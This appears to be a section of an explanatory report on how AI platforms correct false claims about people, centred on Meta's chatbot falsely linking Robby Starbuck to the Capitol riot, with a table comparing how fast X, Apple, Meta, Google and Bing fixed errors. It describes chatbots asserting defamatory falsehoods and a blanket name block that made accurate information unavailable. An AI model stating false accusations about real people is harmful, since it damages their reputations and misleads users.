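Meta's handling of a complaint from Robby Starbuck, the activist who also sued Google, shows the weakness of blocking a name. Meta's chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. According to Fortune, Starbuck asked the company to retract the claim, investigate its cause, add safeguards and tell users what it would do. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck sues Meta, claiming AI chatbot defamed him* reported that a Meta representative told his lawyer on 23 August 2024 that the company had done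 enough and considered the matter closed.

The complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025) alleges that the false output continued for months and that Meta then removed Starbuck's name from its written answers. By April 2025, the chatbot responded to direct questions about him by saying it couldn't help, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the AI Incident Database. But the complaint alleges that a new voice feature was falsely telling people he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the riot. A Meta executive publicly apologised and acknowledged that the company's fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

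Blocking Starbuck's name failed to stop the false claims in another product, and it made accurate information about him harder to find. If a platform confused a vet with a fraudster, the vet would not want every mention of the surgery to disappear.

A block should therefore cover the claim about the person, in any wording and in every product that uses the same model or posts. The system should check each draft against its list of blocked claims before publishing. It should also stop using as evidence the posts that caused the error and any that merely copy them. If prosecutors later charge the shopkeeper with theft, a human reviewer can lift the block after reading the charge. Otherwise, one false accusation could keep all later reporting about a person out of the summaries.

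Each corrected error should also become a test case, with new wording and a different name, so the platform notices if a later model repeats the mistake. These cases belong in a separate set, because engineers will have tuned the system to pass them, and a good score on them would make the system look better at handling new errors than it is.

### How quickly companies have fixed errors

Companies rarely publish how long their corrections take, but lawsuits and news reports allow a rough comparison.

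| False or disputed text | When the company had reason to know | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| X's false story about Klay Thompson | Viral posts in April 2024 pointed out the error | Still up the next day |
| Apple's false headline under the BBC's name | BBC complaint, December 2024 | News summaries suspended about a month later |
| Meta AI's false claims about Starbuck | Complaint in August 2024 | New false claims in April 2025, according to the lawsuit |
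| Google's description of James Keene as serving a life sentence | Complaints in May and June 2025, by his account | Still appearing in June 2026, he alleges |
| Bing summaries that failed NPR's test | Between mid-July and late August 2026 | No summary for those searches by 30 August |

The times are not strictly comparable. Some come from claimants whose allegations no court has tested, and a public post is weaker notice than a lawyer's letter. The table also over-represents slow corrections, because an error that a company fixes in ten minutes seldom leads to a lawsuit.

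The fixes differ in scope as well as speed. Microsoft's fix covered the searches that NPR had reported, so a user who phrased the question differently might still get a false answer. Apple suspended the summaries for a whole category of apps, as Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reported. Willison (2024) wrote in *14th December 2024* that, as he understood it, a small model on each phone produced these summaries. If so, Apple had no central copy of a headline to correct, which may be why it suspended the feature. X has more control because it can withdraw a single summary for everyone at once.

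Outside corrections don't reliably reach the models either. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles about those claims. Multiple models gave misinformation both times.

A platform could make such comparisons much easier by publishing each month how long it typically takes to withdraw a summary after a complaint and how many withdrawn claims reappeared.
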